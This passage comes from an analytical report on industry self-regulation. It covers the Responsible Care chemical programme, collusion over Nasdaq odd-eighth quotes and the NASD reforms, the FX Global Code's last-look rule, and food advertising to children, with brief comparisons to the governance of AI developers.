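| Members, as the model estimates | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model estimates they would have been outside the programme | 4.31 |

The last two rows differ by 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The reduction was 86% for accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 4.31, which nobody could observe. It implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, propensity score matching, which pairs each member's plant with non-members' plants that were similarly likely to belong. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30% if members would otherwise have had about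 2.25 accidents instead of 1.59. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, but its result is easier to believe.

The main estimate is also statistically weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, which many researchers consider too lenient, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. If the smaller estimate is right, though, it would still mean about seven fewer serious accidents a year across 1,037 members' plants. At an average of $26 million in property damage each, that would save around $180 million a year.

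### Why safety might improve while pollution did not

The codes, the members and the meetings were the same in both studies, so the results probably differed because of what companies had to gain. A serious accident can destroy a plant, raise insurance premiums and lead to lawsuits. Many toxic releases were legal, and cutting them brought a company little or no profit.

Preventing accidents also tends to take less money and effort than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, for instance by checking equipment and responding to warnings. A chief executive who has faced awkward questions from peers can order a safety review the next morning, and workers have reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a production process, which may take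 years and a large budget, and workers gain less from it.

Responsible Care may thus have reminded managers to do things that were already in their companies' interest. Peer pressure suits this purpose because leading firms are asking laggards to protect themselves. But when a safeguard mainly benefits people living downwind, a company saves money by ignoring the pressure, and the association had no penalty large enough to outweigh that saving.

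Visibility may have mattered too. The programme was meant to protect the industry's shared reputation, which suffered most from disasters like Bhopal. Slow chemical releases seldom made the national news, so companies could protect that reputation without reducing them.

Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that a forum will find it easier to raise standards against break-ins and thefts, which embarrass the developer and cost it money, than against harms spread thinly among people who are not the developer's customers. This is a guess based on one industry, but it can be tested.

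The accident result may be partly a statistical artefact. To account for firms choosing whether to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of each firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. A law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so joining cost firms with a high share little extra. The method fails if this share also affects accidents directly, for example because firms with a high share had newer equipment. They argue that exhaust filters and machinery guards are separate matters, which is reasonable but impossible to prove.

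*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to a later period, 1995 to 2010, and found no significant safety advantage for members. Either the programme's early benefit ran out or other companies caught up. Federal process safety rules had applied to members and non-members alike since 1992.

### Disputes over measurement

Three choices affect all of these results: whom to compare members with, how to add up different chemicals, and whether to believe what companies report.

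Every study compared members with other American chemical firms. This works only if Responsible Care did not affect those other firms, but its codes were designed to influence some of them. Members were supposed to check the practices of their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and many of these were chemical firms too. If members cut pollution by 20% because of the programme, and pressed their suppliers into cutting it by 20% as well, a comparison of the two groups would show no effect. King and Lenox's finding that non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 is consistent with this, although new laws and public pressure are at least as likely to be the cause. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's overall progress to public pressure and more efficient production.

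The spillover argument is only a partial defence of the programme. It might explain why members did no better than others, but not why they would do worse.

Weighting chemicals by toxicity can reverse the result for a single plant. Suppose a factory cuts its releases of isopropyl alcohol by 100,000 pounds and increases its releases of arsenic by 30 pounds. Its total releases have fallen by weight, but on King and Lenox's scale the alcohol counts for 20 units and the arsenic for 30, so the factory has become dirtier. Their weights come from rules about sudden spills and may not reflect the danger of breathing small amounts for years. Their scale correlated only moderately with a new one from the Environmental Protection Agency (0.43) and weakly with one from Purdue University (0.13), but using the Purdue scale did not change their findings. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a different set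 of government weights and also found no benefit from Responsible Care, so the choice of scale probably does not determine the result.

The quality of the reports is harder to check, because companies supply the figures for the register themselves. King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have reported more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. If one group always understates its releases by the same proportion, its measured rate of improvement is unaffected. But if its reporting becomes more accurate, the data can hide real improvement, so a code that made companies more honest could look like a failure. For example, if a member cuts its true releases from 100 to 80 while better measurement raises the share it reports from 80% to 100%, its reported releases are 80 in both years, and the data don't show the 20% cut.

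The register also doesn't record how much each plant produced. King and Lenox estimated changes in plant size partly from a company-reported ratio of each year's production to the previous year's. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, that ratio was sometimes nearly useless, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They used yearly employee numbers instead, though a plant can increase production without hiring anyone.

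Serious accidents are easier to count than vapour is to measure, so the accident data are probably more accurate, but such accidents are rare, which makes the estimates imprecise. Neither kind of data covers emergency planning or transport, where members may have done better.

### Adding outside auditors

Outsiders doubted self-assessment from early on. Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for an Australian research council, identified its weaknesses six years before King and Lenox published their figures. In 1992 an American campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, judging by Li and colleagues' account. When the group repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information.

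In the mid-1990s the association introduced voluntary reviews. A team of managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community visited a member to check whether it had a system for meeting the codes. The team would record that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, for example, but would not assess whether the plan would work.

By 2002 the law also required most of what Responsible Care asked of its members, so they were largely promising to do what their competitors already legally had to do. The share of the code's requirements that went beyond the law fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002, according to Quality Digest. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little support.

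In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, after what Quality Digest describes as an intense debate among members. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. The association responded to their findings in 2002 by saying it had already replaced the old codes.

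*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new arrangement, under which each company had to run a management system, a continuous cycle of setting goals, acting on them, checking the results and making corrections. Accredited auditing firms inspected each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Companies could combine this with certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. All members had to pass their first audit between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* still lists outside audits as a requirement.

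Because every member had to be certified at about the same time, researchers could compare how members' and non-members' performance changed after 2005. If members' releases fell from 100 to 80 while non-members' fell from 60 to 48, both groups improved by 20%, so the members' improvement could not be credited to the audits.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. The finding held under several assumptions about why firms belonged to the program. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

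The accident finding is the weaker of the two. The study had 10,315 yearly observations, which at 1990s accident rates would include only about 115 to 165 serious accidents. A modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The emissions study used a more continuous measure, so a large effect should have shown up.

The most likely explanation is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, but the company still chose the goals. A firm that planned to cut its emissions by 1% a year and did so could pass as easily as one that planned 10%. The White House accord has the same weakness. Outside auditing makes it harder to lie about compliance, but lying was probably not the main problem in Responsible Care.

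Studies of ISO 14001 are more encouraging. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the two most systematic comparisons found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones, even though that standard doesn't set emission levels either. Those plants had chosen certification individually, often to satisfy a customer, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member, including those with no interest in the goals behind it. Audits may mainly help companies that want to improve, rather than those that only want to keep their membership.

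According to the Tuck School, King's list of features that successful programmes share includes impartial compliance checks, a forum for discussing and revising the rules, and pressure from campaign groups or a government able to discipline members. Responsible Care had the forum from the beginning and added the checks in 2005. It still lacked the discipline, because the association's heaviest penalty was expulsion, which it had never used as of 2000.

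## Finance: Nasdaq dealers and the foreign exchange code

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had the disciplinary power that Responsible Care lacked. It was a self-regulatory body, meaning one that an industry runs or funds to set or enforce rules for its members. American law required it to police the dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges, and it could fine or expel them. Yet for years it did nothing about a pricing habit that cost investors money, although traders had described it to NASD committees.

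The FX Global Code, published in 2017, is a voluntary set of principles for trading currencies. The committee that maintains it cannot punish anyone. But the committee includes central bankers, and when the market disagreed about a dealer's right to refuse a trade, the committee chose the stricter reading.

### Why dealers avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD also owned Nasdaq, the second largest stock market in the United States. Several dealers, called market makers, each quoted a price at which they would buy a share (the bid) and a higher price at which they would sell it (the ask). There was no central auction. The dealers earned part of their income from the gap between the two prices, known as the spread. Prices normally moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

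The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that supervised the NASD, gives an example with three dealers in one stock.

| Dealer | Buys at | Sells at | Dealer's own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 | 75 cents |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 | 75 cents |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 | 75 cents |
| Best prices on the screen | $20.50 | $20.75 | 25 cents |

The last row matters most to small investors, because dealers normally filled their orders at the best prices on the screen. If C raised its bid by an eighth of a dollar, to $20.625, the gap between the best prices would halve, and someone selling 1,000 shares would receive $125 more. But each dealer usually filled its own customers' orders and matched the best quote, so A and B would also have to pay the higher price, and every dealer's income would fall.

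By convention, a Nasdaq dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more quoted prices only in multiples of 25 cents, never in odd eighths such as $20.125 or $20.375. To use odd eighths, a dealer first had to narrow its spread below 75 cents, which made trading riskier. When every dealer quoted in multiples of 25 cents, the best bid and the best ask could not be less than 25 cents apart.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple. If dealers had used every eighth equally, half the quotes would have been odd. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the gap, and neither did the theory that traders prefer round prices because they make bargaining quicker. The result raised the question of whether dealers were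 tacitly colluding, though prices alone could not prove an agreement.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Dealers' costs of trading Microsoft shares can hardly have halved overnight. The press reports may not have been the only cause, because NASD officials had met market makers at the investment bank Bear Stearns on 24 May and urged them to narrow their spreads.

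Companies that left Nasdaq provide better evidence on costs. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, followed 472 stocks that moved to the New York or American stock exchange between 1983 and 1992. The table gives the average cost per share of a single trade, measured as the difference between the price paid and the midpoint of the bid and ask quotes.

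| Stocks | On Nasdaq | After moving |
|---|---|---|
| 239 with almost no odd-eighth quotes | 25 cents | 7 cents |
| 233 with both odd and even eighths | 11 cents | 7 cents |

If the first group had cost more to trade for some natural reason, such as the companies being small or volatile, it should have stayed more expensive after the move. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, which is a reason for caution, but the comparison is simple and other researchers could check the prices.

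Some economists thought collusion was the wrong explanation. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed the pattern to preferencing, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not it has the best quote. A dealer that improves its price then attracts little new business, so it has little reason to do so. Preferencing probably contributed to the wide spreads, but it does not explain why dealers telephoned competitors to complain about better prices, as government investigators found they did.

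### How the dealers kept each other in line

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) describes a two-year investigation in which officials questioned more than 225 people under oath and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' phone calls. Traders who quoted odd eighths without narrowing their own spreads could expect a call asking them to stop, and some dealers refused to trade with them. One trader told the SEC that he gave way as a junior trader because "I wanted to be accepted".

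The dealers treated the convention as a matter of professional ethics. In 1989 the newsletter of the Security Traders Association of New York mistakenly reported that a speaker had called breaking the convention "clearly ethical". The association printed a correction with the word "UNETHICAL" in capitals.

Dealers quoted differently on Instinet, a private trading system for professionals that the public could not see. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. According to the SEC, about 85% of the quotes they placed on Instinet were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Dealers could evidently afford to offer better prices, and did so where this would not change what ordinary investors paid.

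The Department of Justice found no sign that the dealers had ever met to agree on the convention. It was at least three decades old, and no witness could say how it had begun. Senior traders taught it to new ones. A shared standard can thus take hold without a forum or a vote, so it is hard to know whether the lack of a formal decision in a body like the EU's Signatory Taskforce means much. The Nasdaq convention was also more harmful than the lowest common denominator in the earlier example of testing hours. In that example, the company that tested for 800 hours could continue to do so, whereas a Nasdaq dealer who treated customers better than the norm risked losing business with the other dealers.

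### What the NASD knew

On 27 June 1990 the NASD's Trading Committee discussed a letter from the New York Stock Exchange telling a Nasdaq company that Nasdaq's spreads were wider. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others explained that anyone who broke it would get telephone calls. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for the Security Traders Association of New York and referred the complaint to that association, which had declared better prices unethical the year before. The SEC later wrote that this left the problem with "the persons with the least incentive to address the issues effectively".

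In June 1992 a senior NASD executive reported to its top managers that peer pressure was discouraging dealers from narrowing spreads, and recommended protecting them from harassment. The managers did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication for $1,000, in case poor results brought bad publicity.

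The main reason for this inaction was probably who sat on the committees. Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that ran Nasdaq and proposed its trading rules. Committees of members also decided whether NASD staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged the case. Investors had no comparable representation.

The NASD's rule against excessive spreads may have made matters worse. No dealer's spread could exceed 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the same stock. Suppose every dealer has a 75-cent spread, which puts the limit at 94 cents. If two dealers narrow theirs to 50 cents, the average of the three narrowest falls to 58 cents and the limit to 73 cents, so every dealer still at 75 cents breaks the rule. Dealers who wanted to stay at 75 cents so had another reason to stop their rivals from narrowing.

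The GPAI Code could have a similar effect because its glossary ties best practice to what developers accept. A company that tests more thoroughly may raise what the AI Office expects of everyone, so its competitors might prefer that it didn't. No one has found the AI companies doing anything of this kind, and they have less contact with each other than traders who spoke every day.

Enforcement figures show which rules the NASD prioritized. The SEC counted formal cases against the larger firms, those that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange.

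| Type of case | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Excessive spreads | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Late or inaccurate trade reports | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Violations were common. For most of 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, about 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. The number of cases over quotes and trade reports rose in 1995, after the NASD learned that the SEC was concerned about these areas.

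The NASD was much stricter with firms that the dealers disliked. Some brokers traded quickly against dealers' quotes through an automated system for small orders. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the system's rules and carried out special inspections. In New York, committees made up mostly of people from market-making firms delayed membership applications from companies that seemed likely to use the system heavily. As in the boiler case, people with a commercial interest could use a rulebook against their competitors.

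### The settlements and the reforms

The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 and settled the same day, without an admission of guilt. The dealers promised not to follow the convention or harass anyone who narrowed a spread. Each firm had to record and listen to 3.5% of its traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and send the department any suspicious call within ten business days. Government lawyers could also arrive unannounced and listen. The White House accord on AI contains nothing comparable. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Case Against Brokers* reported that a federal judge approved the settlement over the objections of investors' lawyers.

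Those investors won a separate $1.03 billion settlement from 37 brokerages, which also denied wrongdoing. It was the largest civil antitrust settlement up to that time, according to CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd*. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) reported that the money went to about 1.25 million claimants who had traded any of 1,659 stocks between May 1989 and July 1996. The average was roughly $820 each before legal fees.

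In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and federal law. Without admitting or denying the failures, the NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. A committee led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, had found that the NASD's Trading Committee was "quite literally, a traders' committee", and the NASD had already begun to reorganise on the Rudman committee's advice.

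The NASD split its work between two subsidiaries, one to regulate dealers and one to run Nasdaq. People from outside the industry received a majority of seats on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's board. Staff no longer needed permission from a committee of dealers to bring a case, and professional hearing officers ran disciplinary hearings. Industry representatives kept a majority on each hearing panel because the SEC still wanted their knowledge of the market.

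The NASD later sold Nasdaq. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which still supervises American brokers. FINRA is also a self-regulatory body and is funded largely by fees and fines from its members, but public representatives outnumber industry ones on its board, and the SEC must approve most of its rules.

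The timing doesn't support crediting the public board members with making shares cheaper to trade. Spreads in the best-known stocks fell in May 1994, when dealers faced bad publicity and the first lawsuits were about to be filed, roughly two years before the new board took over. Spreads fell again after new SEC rules, which took effect in stages from 20 January 1997, required dealers who posted better prices on systems such as Instinet to let the public see those prices on Nasdaq. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) report that this second fall was significant.

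The public members had a different task: making it harder for dealers to bury the next complaint. It is hard to measure whether they succeeded, since prevented scandals can't be counted. Still, the 1990 meeting is a strong argument for having them. An outsider on the Trading Committee would have had no reason to send the matter to a traders' association, and would at least have been a witness.

### The FX Global Code and its committee

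The currency market is far larger than any stock market, and much of its trading takes place off exchanges, with little direct regulation. In 2014 and 2015, global banks paid more than $10 billion in fines over alleged manipulation, according to *forex rule book closes window on look* (2017). Traders at rival banks had used chat rooms to share information about clients' orders and coordinate their own trading.

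Central banks and market participants responded by writing the FX Global Code, publishing the first part in May 2016 and the full text in May 2017. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), whose members come from central banks and private firms in the main trading centres, keeps it up to date. A firm adopts the Code by publishing a statement of commitment, and more than a thousand have done so.

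The Code creates no legal duties, but many central banks expect the banks they trade with to follow it, and no large currency dealer wants to lose a central bank as a client. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also said it expects senior managers to be able to show that their firms follow the Code. A firm outside Britain that rarely deals with a central bank faces much less pressure to comply.

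### The argument over "last look"

Last look is a dealer's right to refuse a trade after a client has accepted the quoted price. Suppose a client clicks to buy €25 million at $1.1000 per euro. The dealer's computer takes a moment to check the client's credit and whether the price is still current. If the price has risen to $1.1002, the dealer can refuse, and the client must pay $5,000 more elsewhere. Dealers argue that they need this protection because they quote on many screens at once, and faster traders would otherwise exploit slightly out-of-date quotes.

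The most disputed question was whether a dealer could trade for itself during the wait. Suppose it buys €25 million at $1.1000 as soon as the request arrives. If the price rises to $1.1002, it can refuse the order and keep a profit of $5,000. If the price falls, it can accept the order and pass on the euros at $1.1000. The dealer cannot lose, and its purchase may help push up the price for the client.

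In November 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million for using last look to reject client orders that would have lost the bank money, and for giving clients misleading explanations.

In May 2017, the original Principle 17 of the Code described a dealer's trading on a client's request while deciding whether to accept it as "likely inconsistent with good market practice". FX Markets' *GFXC launches last look review* reported that this wording had been one of the most disputed points in the drafting. The word "likely" let dealers argue that their own case was an exception. On the day it published the Code, the committee asked the whole market whether it had got this passage right.

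The GFXC (2017) published a detailed account of the arguments in the 33 responses, about half of which came from banks. About a third of respondents thought that trading during the wait could help clients. They argued that it let dealers accept orders they would otherwise refuse and offer tighter prices, and that if dealers disclosed the practice, clients could decide for themselves. This group included banks, trade associations, proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) and a trading venue.

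About two thirds disagreed. They argued that a dealer that can both trade on a request and refuse it has a conflict of interest, and that disclosure does not help clients on anonymous platforms, who cannot tell which dealer they are dealing with. Many knew of no evidence that clients benefited. This group included banks, trading firms and venues, as well as asset managers, who are among the clients. In its account, the committee does not mention any asset manager on the other side.

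Most of the respondents who wanted stronger wording were banks. They may have been thinking of their clients, and a bank that had stopped the practice after the scandals would also have had a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule. Self-interest favoured the stricter reading here, as it can when the largest members also have the most to lose from another scandal.

In December 2017 the committee replaced "likely inconsistent" with an instruction that dealers "should not conduct trading activity that utilises the information" during the wait. This covers changing prices on electronic platforms as well as buying and selling. For example, a dealer that receives a request for €25 million and raises its euro price elsewhere breaks the principle, but one that keeps updating its prices from ordinary market data does not.

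The committee also wrote an exception for "cover and deal", in which a bank buys the currency from a larger dealer before completing the client's order. This arrangement is common at small regional banks that do not want to take currency risk. The exception applies only if the client has explicitly agreed, the bank passes on the whole amount it traded, and the bank documents and discloses the arrangement. Passing on the whole amount matters most, because it stops the bank from keeping a profitable purchase for itself.

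This is a good example of making a general term precise without letting the least willing member decide. The committee found out which businesses had real difficulty with the strict rule and wrote a narrow exception for them, instead of keeping "likely" to satisfy the minority. AI companies that publish downloadable models could need a similar exception if "adequate monitoring" comes to mean analysing users' conversations.

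The result was also limited because the committee put several proposals outside its task. Some respondents wanted to phase out last look, limit how long dealers could wait before accepting or refusing a trade, or stop dealers from refusing trades when the price moved against them but not when it moved in their favor. These changes might have cost dealers more than the ban did.

### Later guidance and what anyone knows about adoption

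The committee returned to the subject in its first full review of the Code, described in GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code* (2021). It published a new version in July 2021, with guidance papers on last look and pre-hedging (trading ahead of an expected client order). It also introduced standard cover sheets for firms' disclosures, so that clients can compare dealers without reading a different legal document from each.

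According to FX News Group's *Global Forex Exchange Committee urges fair “last look” process*, a working group from across the market wrote the last look paper, and the committee invited public comments on a draft. The paper calls on dealers to use last look fairly and predictably, and only for the checks it is meant for. The paper partly answers the questions the committee set aside in 2017.

The most recent version of the Code dates from December 2024. In that review, the committee was mainly concerned with the risk that one side of a trade pays before it receives the other currency, and with how trading platforms use the data that clients generate.

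There appears to be no public survey of how many dealers stopped trading during the last look window after December 2017. The consultation does not provide a count, because only nine of the 33 respondents said how they used last look. Statements of commitment show that firms support the Code as a whole, and the cover sheets show what dealers say they do.

The Nasdaq convention was much easier to detect because the quotes were public, so two professors could find it without anyone's cooperation. In the currency market, only the dealer, the client and sometimes the platform know that a dealer refused a request, and only the dealer knows whether it traded first. A client can still look for warning signs in the refusals. If a dealer refuses 10 of every 100 requests, and the price had moved against the dealer in all ten, it is probably using last look for its own benefit. If the price had moved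 against the dealer in only about half of them, the dealer is more likely to be applying an even-handed check. A platform could publish these figures for each dealer under a code number to preserve anonymity.

AI testing resembles the currency market in this respect, so if a forum agrees on a stricter reading of a code but not on a figure to publish, it will struggle to prove that anything changed.

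### What the central bankers changed

Two thirds of the respondents in 2017 wanted the stricter reading, so the central bankers on the committee did not have to overrule the market. Nobody knows what they would have done if the dealers had been united against it. The central bankers' clearest influence was probably on procedure. In 1990 a committee of Nasdaq dealers heard a complaint about a practice that profited dealers and referred it to the dealers' association. In 2017 a committee that included public officials consulted everyone in the market, including clients, on a similar complaint, and published the arguments on both sides along with the reasons for its decision.

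Central bankers also have reason to want the currency market to work well, whether or not they win a particular trade. However, they know less than dealers about how trading systems behave, and the committee relied on private firms for most of the technical arguments. The AI Office is in a similar position as chair of the Signatory Taskforce, but it has not published the members' arguments as the currency committee did.

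## Advertising: food marketing to children and the UK advertising code

American food companies had even more freedom than currency dealers to interpret their own code, because each company wrote its own definition of "healthier" products and was judged by it. In November 2006, ten companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative with the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a non-profit that runs several self-regulation schemes. Members promised that at least half of their advertising to children under 12 would promote healthier products or healthy living. Nearly all promised to advertise only healthier products to children, or not to advertise to them at all.

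The companies had good reason to act. Earlier that year the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, had concluded that food marketing was putting children's health at risk. It recommended that Congress pass a law if voluntary efforts failed to shift television advertising towards healthy food.

### Each company's own definition of "healthier"

Members could propose their own nutrition standards, which had to be consistent with established scientific or government standards and approved by the Council. The Council of Better Business Bureaus (2011) explained in a submission to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that, under some of these standards, a product could qualify just by having 25% less sodium than the usual version or by coming in a 100-calorie pack. A soup could therefore pass by cutting its sodium from 1,000 mg to 750 mg, although federal rules allow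 no more than 480 mg in a single food labelled "healthy".

Kunkel, McKinley and Wright (2009), in *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised*, a study commissioned by the advocacy group Children Now, tested what these definitions allowed. They recorded 139 children's programmes on seven American networks between February and April 2009 and found 534 food advertisements. Members placed 381 of these, and all 381 complied with the company's promise.

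The complying products included Lucky Charms, Froot Loops, Cookie Crisp and Reese's Puffs. Cocoa Puffs, a chocolate-flavoured cereal, qualified because General Mills allowed up to 12 grams of added sugar per serving. It would have failed Kraft's guideline, which limited added sugar to 25% of calories. One McDonald's advertisement showed the clown Ronald McDonald getting ready for bed and did not mention food. The researchers counted it as compliant because a Happy Meal that met the company's standard appeared on his bedside table for one second.

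Kunkel and colleagues also combined the strictest rule that any member had set on each nutrient. Each rule was evidently practical for at least one company, but only 12% of the children's meals and 8% of the cereals that members advertised met all of them. The cereals that passed were Cheerios and Rice Krispies.

### The government's proposal and the industry's answer

In 2009 the US Congress told four federal agencies to recommend standards for food marketed to children. In April 2011 the agencies published their proposal, the Interagency Working Group on Food Marketed to Children's *Preliminary Proposed Nutrition Principles to Guide Industry Self-Regulatory Efforts* (2011). The principles were voluntary, and the agencies said they were not seeking comments as a basis for regulation. David Vladeck of the FTC also denied that his agency planned to sue companies that ignored them. The nutrition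 scholar Marion Nestle called his statement the saddest thing she had read in ages in *How Washington gives marketing to kids a free pass* (2011).

The Council replied on 14 July 2011 with uniform criteria for ten types of food, which it offered as a "viable alternative". The table compares the two sets of limits for an ordinary children's cereal with a 30-gram serving.

| Per 30-gram serving | Government proposal | Industry criteria |
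|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 8 g of added sugar | 10 g of total sugar |
| Sodium | 210 mg by 2016, 84 mg by 2021 | 290 mg |
| Saturated fat | 0.6 g | 1.5 g |
| Required ingredients | About 12–15 g of whole grain, or an equivalent amount of other healthy foods | Half a serving of a healthy food group (8 g of whole grain), or 10% of the daily value of one essential nutrient |
| Audience | Ages 2 to 17 | Under 12 |
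| Starting date | 2016 | End of 2013 |

The sugar limits are closer than they look, because the industry's figure includes sugar that occurs naturally in ingredients such as fruit. The ingredient rules differ much more. A company can meet the industry's requirement by adding vitamin D or iron to a cereal that contains no whole grain. The Council noted in its submission that all the cereals its members advertised already provided essential vitamins and minerals.

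The Council argued that the government's limits were unworkable in combination. Companies would have to add whole grains, which taste bitter to children, while cutting salt as well as the sugar that hides the bitterness. The agencies expected a large percentage of products on the market to fail the limits. Of 354 food advertisements that researchers recorded on children's television in 2013, 1.4% would have met every part of the proposal. Public health advocates could cite that figure as proof of how poor the food was, and companies could cite it as proof that the limits were unrealistic.

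Nutritionists and scientists from the member companies spent a year drawing up the uniform criteria with the Council. Their involvement explains why the criteria were practical and why many products needed little or no change. Of the 25 cereals that members could advertise in 2011, 21 already had no more than 10 grams of sugar. Some had contained 15 or 16 grams before the initiative, so companies had made real improvements, but mostly before the uniform limit.

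The sodium limit for children's meals shows how the committee reasoned. A Burger King breakfast meal with apple juice contained 600 mg of sodium, the federal limit for a meal labelled "healthy". With milk instead, it contained 735 mg. The committee wanted to encourage milk, so it set the limit for all meals at 740 mg, which was 735 rounded up to the next figure a label could show. Encouraging milk is sensible, but the rule also allows 740 mg in a meal with juice. The government's proposal handled this more precisely by not counting the sodium naturally in milk.

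The Council acknowledged that some limits were looser than those a member had previously set, but judged the criteria stricter overall. It called them "purposefully flexible to encourage greater participation". The cereal limit, like the majority vote in the earlier example of testing hours, could have a mixed effect. It lowered the amount of sugar companies could include from 12 grams to 10, but Kraft's old guideline would have allowed only 7.5 grams in a cereal with 120 calories per serving.

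The government agencies never published a final version of their proposal. In October 2011, after heavy lobbying, officials told Congress that they would narrow it, for example by dropping most of the limits on marketing to teenagers. That December, Congress barred the agencies from completing their report until they had weighed its costs and benefits.

This sequence resembles the voluntary action to forestall a law that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled, although the government was proposing guidance, not a law, and lobbying probably did more than the new criteria to stop it. The Council also said it began its review because new federal dietary guidelines were due. But the agencies had published draft standards in December 2009, so the companies knew what the government wanted before their committee started work.

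### What children saw on television

Dale Kunkel's research group studied American children's television four times between 2005 and 2013. It used a federal rating system for parents that sorts food into "Go" (almost any time), "Slow" (several times a week at most) and "Whoa" (only on special occasions). *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) compared 2007, when the first promises took effect, with 2013. The last column of the table shows advertisements for "Whoa" foods per hour, calculated by multiplying food advertisements per hour by the share in that category.

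| Year | Food advertisements in the sample | Per hour | Share in the poorest category | Poorest-category advertisements per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 557 | 10.9 | 84.0% | 9.2 |
| 2007 | 625 | 8.5 | 79.4% | 6.7 |
| 2009 | 534 | 7.6 | 72.5% | 5.5 |
| 2013 | 354 | 6.4 | 80.5% | 5.2 |

The share in the poorest category was about the same in 2013 as in 2007, and the researchers found no significant improvement. They blamed weak standards and companies that had not joined. Every member had again kept its promise, but Kunkel told a reporter that the companies' efforts had "barely moved the needle", according to WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015).

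The hourly figures are more favourable to the industry. In an hour of viewing, a child saw about four fewer advertisements for the least nutritious foods in 2013 than in 2005. Five members that accounted for 15% of the advertisements in 2005, including Hershey and PepsiCo, had none in the 2009 sample. But some of the advertising probably moved to websites and games. In 2009, 57% of food advertisements promoted a company website, up from 19% in 2005.

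The changes in nutritional quality are also hard to credit to the initiative. Between 2005 and 2009, the share of members' advertisements in the poorest nutritional category fell from 78.7% to 68.5%. Among companies that had not joined, it fell further, from 98.7% to 82.9%. Unlike the dirty chemical firms in Responsible Care, the companies that joined were already advertising healthier products than the others, so simply comparing the two groups in 2009 would overstate the initiative's effect.

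The rating system also affects the results. *Go-Slow-Whoa* has only three grades, so a company could cut the sugar in a cereal by a quarter and still get the worst grade. By a different measure, the members did even worse. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* cites research finding that 98% of their advertisements on children's programmes in 2009 were for products high in fat, sugar or sodium.

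### The uniform criteria in practice

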